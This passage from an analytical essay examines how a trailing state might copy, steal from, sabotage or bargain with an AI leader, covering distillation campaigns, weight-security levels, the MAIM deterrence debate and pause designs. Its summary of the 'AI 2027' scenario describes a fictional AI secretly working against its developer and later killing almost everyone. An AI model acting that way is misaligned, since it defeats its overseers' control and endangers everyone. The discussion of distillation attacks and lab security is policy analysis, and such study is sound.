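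Distillation needs no spies, but the copier has to train its own model and can copy only what the leader lets customers use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). It is unclear how closely the models really match. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that training on copied reasoning also helps a model with subjects the copied exchanges barely touch. But Kimi K3, which American officials say Moonshot trained partly on Claude's answers, did much worse in the government hacking tests than in the general rankings.

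Building on open models is legal and usually free, and nobody can take the weights back once they are published. But the copier gets only what someone chose to publish, and Epoch's recent comparison found that open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Because many of the leading open models are Chinese, this route would currently help a trailing United States more than a trailing China. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

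Nobody has measured how long each advantage lasts, so the last column below is a judgement based on how each kind of copying works.

| Route | What the copier gets | Chips it still needs | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | A complete model | Enough to run many copies | Months, until the leader's next major model |
| Stealing methods | The ability to train similar models | Enough for a full training run | Possibly years, until better methods replace them |
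| Distillation | Some abilities of a model in public use | Enough to train the copy | Months, then the copier must repeat it |
| Open models | Whatever the publisher released | Enough to adapt and run it | The copier keeps the model, but it ages |

### What a court has established

The best-proven theft involved trade secrets about computing systems, not model weights. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). He had taken thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology. The department called the case the first successful prosecution over AI theft by China (The Washington Times, 2026). In September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison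 for stealing secrets about AI supercomputing (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

Economic espionage means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government, whether or not that government ordered the theft. A Justice Department official said Ding, an engineer, stole while pursuing business ventures aligned with the Chinese government. This does not show that Beijing sent him.

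### The accusations of distillation

Chinese companies are accused of copying far more than Ding did, but the proof is weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek and others of similar copying in a memo to Congress, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony for a House committee in April. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

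By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies of distillation and had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation at the end of September (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The American government made its own accusation in September, in a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory titled *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), and said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. If the agencies are right, Beijing probably let its companies copy, which is weaker evidence of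 a state's willingness to steal than an order would be.

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, and that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In April, the embassy had dismissed the White House's accusation as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who said that distillation is a common technique and that the complaints aim to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common, and says laboratories routinely use it on their own models. It objects to the fake accounts and breaches of its terms,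 which Tian's defence does not address. SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic accused in September.

The agencies' document has at least one error in its chronology. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, and neither American model existed until later that year. The claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 could be true, but it would be surprising, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. If it is true, a company can benefit from a leader's new model within weeks.

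It seems very likely that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, since two companies and three agencies describe it, with dates and counts for many of the campaigns. It is harder to judge how much this contributed to China's progress. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development. But if Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to about 300 billion tokens, or 1 per cent of a 30-trillion-token training set. Examples of good reasoning are worth far more per token than ordinary web pages, so this small share could still have had a large effect, but the company still had to gather most of its text and train most of its model in the usual way. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on chip exports, also has an interest in making the copying look decisive.

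Some of the copying may also have misled outsiders about the size of the gap. Anthropic says that over ten days, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anyone who tested Kimi through that service might have been measuring Claude. Testing a downloaded copy of Kimi would avoid this problem.

### Whether a laboratory could keep out a state

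As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful thief would try to stay hidden and a government that discovered the theft might keep it secret. In April 2026, contractors used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's restricted models, without permission. They had access for roughly two weeks, but nobody took the weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

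RAND has a five-level scale for how well a company protects its model weights. At level 3 a laboratory can keep out criminals, but only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop skilled government hackers. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said this was "well below" what they would need against China.

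Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Faisal notes that Anthropic's August risk report said its safeguards were not designed to stop the most sophisticated insiders and state hackers. The report added that no frontier developer met the standard needed to stop them. Anthropic has a strong incentive to make its security look good, so this admission is better evidence than the leaked ratings.

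Rosen's security recommendations include cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting what employees can see. Mehta reports that such measures could slow the development of models, so a company with a rival close behind has a reason to postpone them. A leader that cuts corners in this way makes it easier for the trailing side to steal its models.

### Theft in "AI 2027"

The best-known story of such a theft is in "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It follows two fictional rivals, the American company OpenBrain and the Chinese company DeepCent. In mid-2026 China's leaders decide they are losing, gather their best researchers and many of their chips at one guarded site, and plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice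 and improve its security. They therefore have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one.

They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that can speed up AI research. The American president responds by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. China still has far fewer chips, so the theft narrows the gap but doesn't close it. By October DeepCent is about two months behind OpenBrain, which finds signs that its own newest system is working against it. A committee must decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending the committee keeps using it because China is so close, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other it slows down, and the United States regains time for safety work by pooling its companies' computing power.

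The theft is essential to the plot because it turns a comfortable lead into one too short for a long investigation. But this is a scenario, and its authors chose when the theft happens and that it succeeds. They assumed that the leading laboratory would have reached RAND's level 3 by the middle of 2026, which is close to, or slightly better than, the ratings reported in December. They also assumed that China would by then have begun a centralised national project, but there is still no clear public sign of one.

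The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved its forecasts later during 2025, then sharply earlier in November 2026. It thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress, which is close to the scenario's original schedule. If the group is right, the laboratories have perhaps a year to raise their security from level 3 to a level that could stop a state.

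### A nine-month lead cut to two

"AI 2027" dramatises the argument that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead for the same reason. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he added that American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the model weights. *The Leopold Model*, a critical reply, opposes his call to build superintelligence faster but agrees that without better security the United States would hand its work to its rivals.

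Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and plans to test a new system for six months, which would leave it three months ahead. Then a theft cuts its lead from nine months to two. The full tests would now leave it four months behind, and if it insists on keeping a one-month lead, it can test for only one month. If its advisers put the risk of losing control at 5 per cent after six months of tests and 16 per cent after one, the theft has added 11 percentage points to that risk, even if the thief never does anything unsafe.

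The theft might also have stopped the trailing power from rushing to build its own system, with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance that it would have rushed if it had no prospect of stealing the weights. Assume that the theft removes any reason to rush, and that the risks are independent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.95 × (1 − 0.2*p*) without the theft and 0.84 with it, so the theft makes the world safer only if *p* is above 58 per cent. If the stolen copy adds a 5 per cent risk of its own, because the thief lacks the leader's safeguards, *p* has to be above 80 per cent.

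These results assume that the leader planned to use its lead for safety testing. If it would have tested for one month regardless of its lead, the theft doesn't shorten its testing, and its own system carries a 16 per cent risk with or without the theft.

| How likely a sprint must be for the theft to reduce the danger | Leader would have tested for six months | Leader would have tested for one month anyway |
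|---|---|---|
| The stolen copy adds no risk | above 58% | any chance at all |
| The stolen copy adds a 5% risk | above 80% | above 25% |

So far there is little evidence that an American company would use half a year of its lead for safety work. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days. A company nine months ahead of China may have an American competitor only two months behind it, which would leave it two months for safety work whether or not China steals anything. Theft by China would greatly reduce the time for safety work only if the American companies had agreed to slow down together, or if their government had made them.

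### When copying would calm the trailing side

The hopeful view is that a trailing state will not take large risks if it can easily keep up by stealing or copying the leader's models. Soviet spies reduced the technical risk of building the first Soviet bomb, but they did not make producing its plutonium safer for the workers. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders while Beijing left many of its chips scattered and underused. A government might do this if it expected to copy the next advance soon after it appeared, or if it doubted that superintelligence was near.

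The calming effect depends on the trailing power expecting to copy again. Distillation can continue for as long as the leader sells access to its models, although each new defence makes it harder. A theft of weights may succeed only once. After that, the trailing power is close behind, but its stolen model will soon be out of date and the leader has improved its security. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile rival that is slightly behind is the most tempted to gamble. A state might think it can win from two months behind, even if a nine-month deficit would look hopeless.

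Trying to stop copying could also make the trailing side more dangerous. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the general public. A leader can therefore protect its best models from distillation by keeping them private, but its rival would then have more reason to steal the weights. Mahmood calls the methods of copying "inherently escalatory" and expects China's security services eventually to help substantially with them. In September, China was already warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

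A state that copies the leader's models may gain their abilities without the means to control them. Anthropic says its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to a distilled model. Stolen weights would retain the refusals the leader had trained into the model, but the thief could train those away and would not have the leader's separate filters and monitoring systems. Those safeguards mostly stop people from misusing a model. To avoid losing control of the model itself, the thief would need the leader's record of what went wrong in testing, which the weights do not contain.

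The danger therefore depends heavily on when the copying happens. A company that distils a model already on sale gets abilities that the leader has tested and millions of people have used, and it does little to shorten the time the leader has for safety work. This kind of copying probably does more to calm a trailing power than to endanger everyone else. Stealing an unreleased model that could automate AI research, before the leader had finished testing it, would be much more dangerous. The thief would be running a system whose faults even its makers did not yet know, and the leader would have a strong reason to cut the tests short.

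## Sabotage and preventive attack

A trailing power that cannot copy the leader's work might try to damage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the best-known version of this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after suffering a surprise attack. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was complete.

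### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to fear a state that rushes towards superintelligence, whether or not it can control the system. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the system endangers every country, including those that took no part in the race.

Only the fear of coming second depends on being behind. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even the leader's allies would be gravely concerned about an uncontrolled superintelligence. A government that risked nuclear war only to avoid second place would be reckless in the sense used here. One that used force purely to prevent a loss of control would not be, because it might have done the same if it were level or ahead.

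The rival could begin with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical strikes on data centres. Each early step serves as a warning, giving the leader a chance to stop before the rival does something more dangerous.

The main red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors without human help. It raises both fears because it could make a short lead decisive and would leave people little chance to supervise the work.

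MAIM is both a description of the current standoff and a proposal for making it safer. According to the description, the AI superpowers already live under this threat because their projects are easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, that the data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, and that most laboratories have lax security. Under the proposal, states would tell each other what would provoke them, accept inspections, and avoid shielding their projects in ways that looked like preparation for a dash to superintelligence.

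The claim that the threat of sabotage already deters states is the weaker half of the argument. Sabotage is easy enough that rivals could act against a leading state, but the threat deters that state only if it expects them to. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 openly aimed at global dominance, which suggests that the US government did not expect its rivals to wreck the attempt.

### Seeing what a rival is building

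A state that wants to stop a recursion has to know when one has begun. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month as the MAIM paper, that a state might misjudge its rival's progress and attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, added that a sudden jump in ability could catch governments off guard. Wildeford and Delaney, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a rival could judge how dangerous a system was even if it could see the building that housed it.

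Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. Governments that could see little of each other's work would be frightened whether or not anyone had written about MAIM, and MAIM at least recommends inspections.

Those inspections matter because they could reduce false alarms. Suppose a leader has a 5 per cent chance of starting a recursion in a given year. Its rival's spies would detect 90 per cent of real recursions, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. The chance of an alarm in a given year is then 14 per cent, and only about a third of alarms are real. A state that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a project that had not started a recursion. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms to 1 per cent, about 83 per cent of alarms would be real.

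Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor intelligence about rivals makes every race more dangerous, but until inspectors are at work, a policy of early sabotage also makes each mistake more harmful. They hope the threat of sabotage will itself persuade states to let inspectors in. It could, but the most dangerous period would come before inspections began. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, still considers the intelligence too unreliable and the threat hard to believe.

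MAIM also depends on the leader staying vulnerable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* concludes that supporters of MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to watch and disrupt the laboratories' projects. But the same weak security would also let rivals steal from the laboratories. One defender of MAIM, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts the theft of model weights as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. Such a theft might well calm a rival that feared domination, but it would also give a second state a system that it could lose control of.

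Even accurate intelligence might arrive too late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, could finish in days or weeks. If it made research ten times as fast and a rival needed four months to notice, confirm and act, the leader would gain more than three years of ordinary progress. If the rival needed two weeks, the leader would gain about five months.

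Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if this one proved too late. The first answer rests on forecasts, as does the objection. The second is sounder, but an earlier line would have to forbid some of the AI-assisted research that companies already do and profit from, so they would resist it much more strongly.

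Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney also think governments may not recognise the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers need little reason to study a rival's technology or prepare to disrupt it, since that is their job even when tensions are low. This reply is convincing for the lowest steps of the ladder. But a strike on another nuclear power needs a political leader's order, and a leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not give it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more inclined than Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could watch an American recursion closely without recognising the danger.

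### Deciding what crosses the line

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, so a leader could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a specific activity, and that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

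The political scientist Karl Mueller supports part of this reply in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He observes that a precise red line lets an opponent safely come right up to it, while a vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away. This suggests that MAIM does not need an exact line.

The comparison with the power grid is less helpful. Research is automated gradually and the developer gains at every step, whereas a blackout is sudden and obvious, and no company makes money by coming close to causing one. If AI systems do a share *f* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. At 50 per cent automation it is twice as fast, at 90 per cent ten times and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Real laboratories would speed up less because experiments also take computing time. Even so, a rival that waited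 for full autonomy before acting would already have allowed a large acceleration, and it would struggle to tell 90 per cent from 99 per cent from the outside.

As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the leader would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage what its rival would not tolerate. Delaney likewise expects China to start with the least violent options, which would leave time to negotiate. But the leader might mistake a covert attack for an accident or the work of a criminal gang, or it might decide that the attacker wanted to overtake it, and speed up in response.

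### Whether the threat deters

The most serious objection is that a leader may have nothing to lose by carrying on. Rehman and colleagues point out that halting a programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. If so, the state might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Abecassis also thinks the damage from sabotage would be too small to stop a determined state.

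Hendrycks and Khoja reply with the weaker claim that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because that state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. It might also choose less risky methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They do not think a state would actually continue under these conditions. But these benefits are mostly delay and information, which fall short of deterrence.

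A better answer follows from their suggestion that states tie the threat to recursion rather than to AI in general. Suppose a leader values superintelligence at 100, its existing AI industry without superintelligence at 60, and losing both at 0. Let *p* be the chance that sabotage succeeds.

| The rival demands an end to | Successful sabotage destroys | Value of complying | Value of continuing | The leader complies if |
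|---|---|---|---|---|
| All advanced AI | The whole industry | 0 | 100(1 − *p*) | never |
| Recursion | The recursion alone | 60 | 100 − 40*p* | never |
| Recursion | The whole industry | 60 | 100(1 − *p*) | *p* is above 40% |

Rehman and colleagues' objection holds in the first two rows, where the leader loses the same thing whether it complies or is attacked. It fails in the third because the leader would be risking an industry it could have kept by complying. A rival therefore has to threaten much more than the activity it wants to stop. But an attack on a country's whole AI industry would come close to an act of war, and the rival might not dare to launch it.

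Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to a nuclear response. The leading power could also promise massive retaliation, protect its data centres and hide its progress, though Wildeford and Delaney admit that this would be risky too.

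Hendrycks and Khoja say critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters by threatening to strike back, whereas sabotage stops the dangerous project directly, so it can work even if the victim never finds out who was responsible. That is true of sabotage that succeeds and stays secret. But a victim that does find out could retaliate, and fear of retaliation could deter the rival from attempting sabotage, a problem that none of their replies resolves.

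They also reject Rehman and colleagues' description of the sabotage threat as "unilateral and coercive", and call the threat self-defence against a state seeking total power. Mueller distinguishes pre-emptive attacks, which try to get in ahead of one the enemy is about to make, from merely preventive ones. A pre-emptive attack may be legal, but a preventive one usually is not. Attacking a laboratory because it might give its government a decisive advantage next year looks much more like prevention.

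### How likely an attack is

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the trailing side. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The product, about 25 per cent, is his estimate of the chance that MAIM will work roughly as its proponents describe.

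Delaney's estimates also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would not back down, a result he does not stress. For every three cases in which sabotage brought a slowdown, there would be two in which it led to war or left the United States damaged, angry and still racing. Delaney treats his three estimates as largely independent, but he also says that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response. The 17 per cent figure is therefore probably too high if Chinese leaders predict American behaviour well.

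An attack that delayed American developers by six months could erase much or all of their lead if Chinese developers kept working. The United States would therefore find it hard to see the attack as purely defensive unless China stopped its own project too. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably offer to limit its own development in exchange for an American slowdown.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, are less alarmed. They consider three scenarios for preventive war and judge that its probability is low in absolute terms. They identify four main variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes from a later version:

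- the shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well the various kinds of preventive action would work
- what those actions would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

Suppose a trailing government sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival will dominate it. An attack would cut that chance by 15 percentage points but raise the risk of nuclear war by 10. The attack is therefore worthwhile only if the government considers nuclear war less than 1.5 times as bad as domination. The other rows change one or two of these assumptions.

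| Situation | Fall in the chance of domination | Rise in the chance of war | Attack only if war is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 points | 10 points | 1.5 times as bad |
| Leaders see a 90% chance of domination | 45 points | 10 points | 4.5 times as bad |
| The rival would soon rebuild, so the danger falls by only a tenth | 3 points | 10 points | 0.3 times as bad |
| Covert sabotage with an equally small effect | 3 points | 1 point | 3 times as bad |
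| An 8% chance of war exists already, and an attack raises it to 10% | 15 points | 2 points | 7.5 times as bad |

Most governments would surely rate nuclear war as more than 1.5 times as bad as second place, even a humiliating one. The starting case therefore favours restraint. The last row is the most worrying, because a government that already expects a war thinks it has little more to lose by starting one.

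According to Import AI, Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to build it will keep its lead. Writers who consider a reckless race unavoidable hold similar beliefs.

But Burdette and Demelash find that the leading state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than a trailing state is to start one to prevent that monopoly. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this ranking but applies it to preventive attacks in general, including actions short of war. A plausible reason is that the first state with AGI would know what the technology could do and might have new ways to use force with little loss, while a trailing state would be attacking a stronger rival because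 of a forecast.

This result is awkward for MAIM, whose threats come mainly from the side that is behind. It also gives the trailing side another danger to consider, since a rival that is allowed to finish may attack to keep its monopoly. Root is more pessimistic about both sides, because mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in his basic model.

### What leaders believe and what they can see

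Mueller distinguishes wanting to attack from deciding to attack. A race to AGI might frighten leaders or make them overconfident, but war would follow only if they also decided that force was a good idea. Rivals have often hated or feared each other without fighting. Wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because everyone can see how destructive they would be, while small, deniable attacks are much harder to deter.

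The threat of losing its own AI project may do little to deter a trailing power from attacking the leader's. Mueller, drawing on his work with Rehman and Mazarr, compares this to chess, where a losing player might gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If China destroyed the leading American project and lost its own in return, it would have given up the weaker of the two. The leader would need to threaten something other than the attacker's AI laboratories, and the attacker might doubt that the leader would escalate that far.

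A state also has little reason to hold back from an attack that takes few resources and carries little risk, even if the attack will probably fail. Covert interference is therefore the most likely form of attack by a trailing power. An action small enough to hide usually does limited damage, however, so covert interference is also less likely than other forms of attack to change the outcome.

Mueller gives two reasons why China might not want to attack. It might be content to copy the leader's work and use the technology better, and an attack would destroy that work. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that a private company had built. The second reason could also favor an attack, since an AGI that Washington could not control might frighten Beijing more. Mueller also accepts that Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat might feel as Japan's leaders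 did in 1941.

Because so much depends on belief, Mueller advises the leading power not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He concedes that the American government has little influence over this compared with companies seeking investment. If a trailing government accepted James Fearon's view that AI is unlikely to defeat nuclear weapons, it would have less reason to take extreme measures. Import AI describes a dilemma for government advisers, since officials who understand how powerful AI may become could prepare for it but might also be more willing to attack.

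In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes from uncertainty about what rivals have built. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is harder to see than missiles because much of it lies in data and private code. States that cannot tell how far a rival has progressed will tend to assume the worst.

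Kreps's remedy is for AGI to arrive sooner and more visibly, which would shorten the period in which states have to guess. She favors moderate openness, with published test results and public signs of how much computing power developers use, but developers would not have to reveal how their systems work. She also hopes AGI would help governments foresee how a rival might react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid blundering into war.

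Kreps's view of ambiguity is compatible with that of MAIM's defenders. It may help a state to be vague about how it would respond to a threat, but vagueness about how close it is to superintelligence may provoke an attack. A leader has reasons to keep both secret, however. Kreps acknowledges that the first side to become more transparent may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not follow.

Kreps's case for speed is weaker than her case for openness. In Burdette and Demelash's analysis, leaders are more tempted to attack when they expect the balance of power to change rapidly. Faster progress gives a trailing power less time to guess wrongly, but also less time to catch up, negotiate or check an alarming report. Kreps wrote in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it could arrive within a year or two, as some forecasters now expect, hurrying would shorten the wait only slightly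 while sacrificing a great deal of caution.

### The record of preventive strikes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons. The targets were also weaker and without nuclear weapons when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that strong states sometimes use force to keep weaker ones from catching up, but they provide little evidence about whether a state that was behind would attack a nuclear-armed leader.

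The United States once considered such a strike against China's bomb programme. In 1963 President Kennedy was so worried about the programme that his envoy in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev about action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials in Washington kept studying an attack, but in September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers rejected an unprovoked American strike. China tested its first bomb the next month.

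The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, so the balance could hardly have favoured the attacker more. Some American officials had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power. Their view supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on the size of the expected shift. If Johnson had believed that China's first bomb would let it dominate the world, he might have chosen differently.

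Weaker states have attacked nuclear sites too, but mainly in wars that had already started. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s. In 1991 Iraq, under heavy bombing by an American-led coalition, fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona, although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. A state at war is already suffering much of the harm that would normally deter it from such an attack.

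The record is short and may omit covert sabotage. It also covers attempts to stop programmes that needed years to recover, whereas a delay of months could decide a close race in AI. Sabotage or attack is therefore more tempting than it was for the governments that considered striking reactors, but the victim is no less able to retaliate.

### Data centres as targets

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon's commercial data centres in the Gulf, away from the front. A year earlier, Wildeford and Delaney had written that people considered missile attacks on data centres unacceptable, and that MAIM could not work until this changed. The strikes are evidence that it has begun to change.

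Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in the Gulf states do not show that a trailing power would attack to avoid losing the race to superintelligence. Iran was not a serious competitor in that race. Amazon used the data centers to rent computing power to ordinary customers, so damage to them could disrupt banks and businesses without setting back the most advanced American research. An attack on American soil against a project that Washington considered vital would carry a far greater risk of nuclear war.

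Even if China took that risk, it would find the American industry difficult to cripple. Mueller notes that the industry is too large and varied for a few limited strikes to be enough. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make it even more resilient, so that an attack would look pointless. A trailing China would therefore have better reasons to spy on the industry than to attack it.

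A trailing United States would have more military options, as Jacob Stokes's proposal to study strikes on Chinese data centres suggests, but it would also have the computing power to catch up without using them. China spreads its chips across many small sites, which slows its training of large models but would also make it hard for an attacker to know when it had hit enough of them.

The danger looks greatest if the two countries are already fighting about something else. Mueller expects that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions. Delaney thinks that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once such a war had begun. A trailing power that would never start a war over a laboratory might target one during a war already under way.

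## When a trailing power would settle or bargain

A trailing power that can neither copy the leader's work nor safely damage it can still gamble or settle for less than first place. It is more likely to settle if it can survive defeat, trusts the leader to share some of the benefits, and can check that the leader is being careful. It is also more likely to settle if staying close behind takes few resources, because it then doesn't keep falling further behind.

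### The price of settling

The earlier example of a gamble shows how much these conditions matter. Gambling raised the chance of winning from 10 to 25 per cent but added a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. With victory worth 100 and defeat worth 0, gambling was the better choice only if catastrophe was worth more than −100. Each row of the table after the first changes one thing about this example.

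| Situation | Gamble only if catastrophe is worth more than |
|---|---|
| Original example | −100 |
| The leader's own system, if it wins, has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe | −167 |
| Following closely gives a 20% chance of winning without a gamble | −33 |
| The leader promises a share that makes defeat worth 40, and the loser gives the promise even odds | −60 |
| The loser is certain to receive that share | −20 |

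A government that valued catastrophe at −50 would gamble in the original example. It would concede if it was certain to receive the promised share, but would still gamble if it only half believed the promise. A government that valued catastrophe at −150 would concede to a careful leader. If the leader was careless, it would gamble, because holding back would no longer keep it safe.

Japan once accepted second place on terms like these. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000, or 60 per cent as much. Japanese admirals had wanted 70 per cent, but the United States could easily have outbuilt Japan, and nobody could hide a battleship. The Americans and the British also agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to attack Japan.

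The bargain lasted about 14 years. Japan put more effort into cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number, and in 1934 it announced it would leave. In 1941 it attacked Pearl Harbor. So a state can accept an inferior position and later go to war over it, once new leaders see the terms as worse than their predecessors did.

China already meets one of the conditions, since it has followed closely with far fewer chips. That might not last if AI systems took over most AI research.

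### Who gains from a pause

An agreement to pause affects the two sides differently even when it applies the same rule to both. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both countries work at the same speed. Under a freeze, both stop where they are, and China stays six months behind. Under a cap, neither may build anything more capable than the best American system, so China can keep working until it matches that system.

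| During a 12-month agreement | Freeze | Cap at the American level |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag | Six months throughout | None after the first six months |
| Secret work China needs to take the lead | More than six months | Any at all, once it is level |
| What the United States gives up | Time | Time and its lead |

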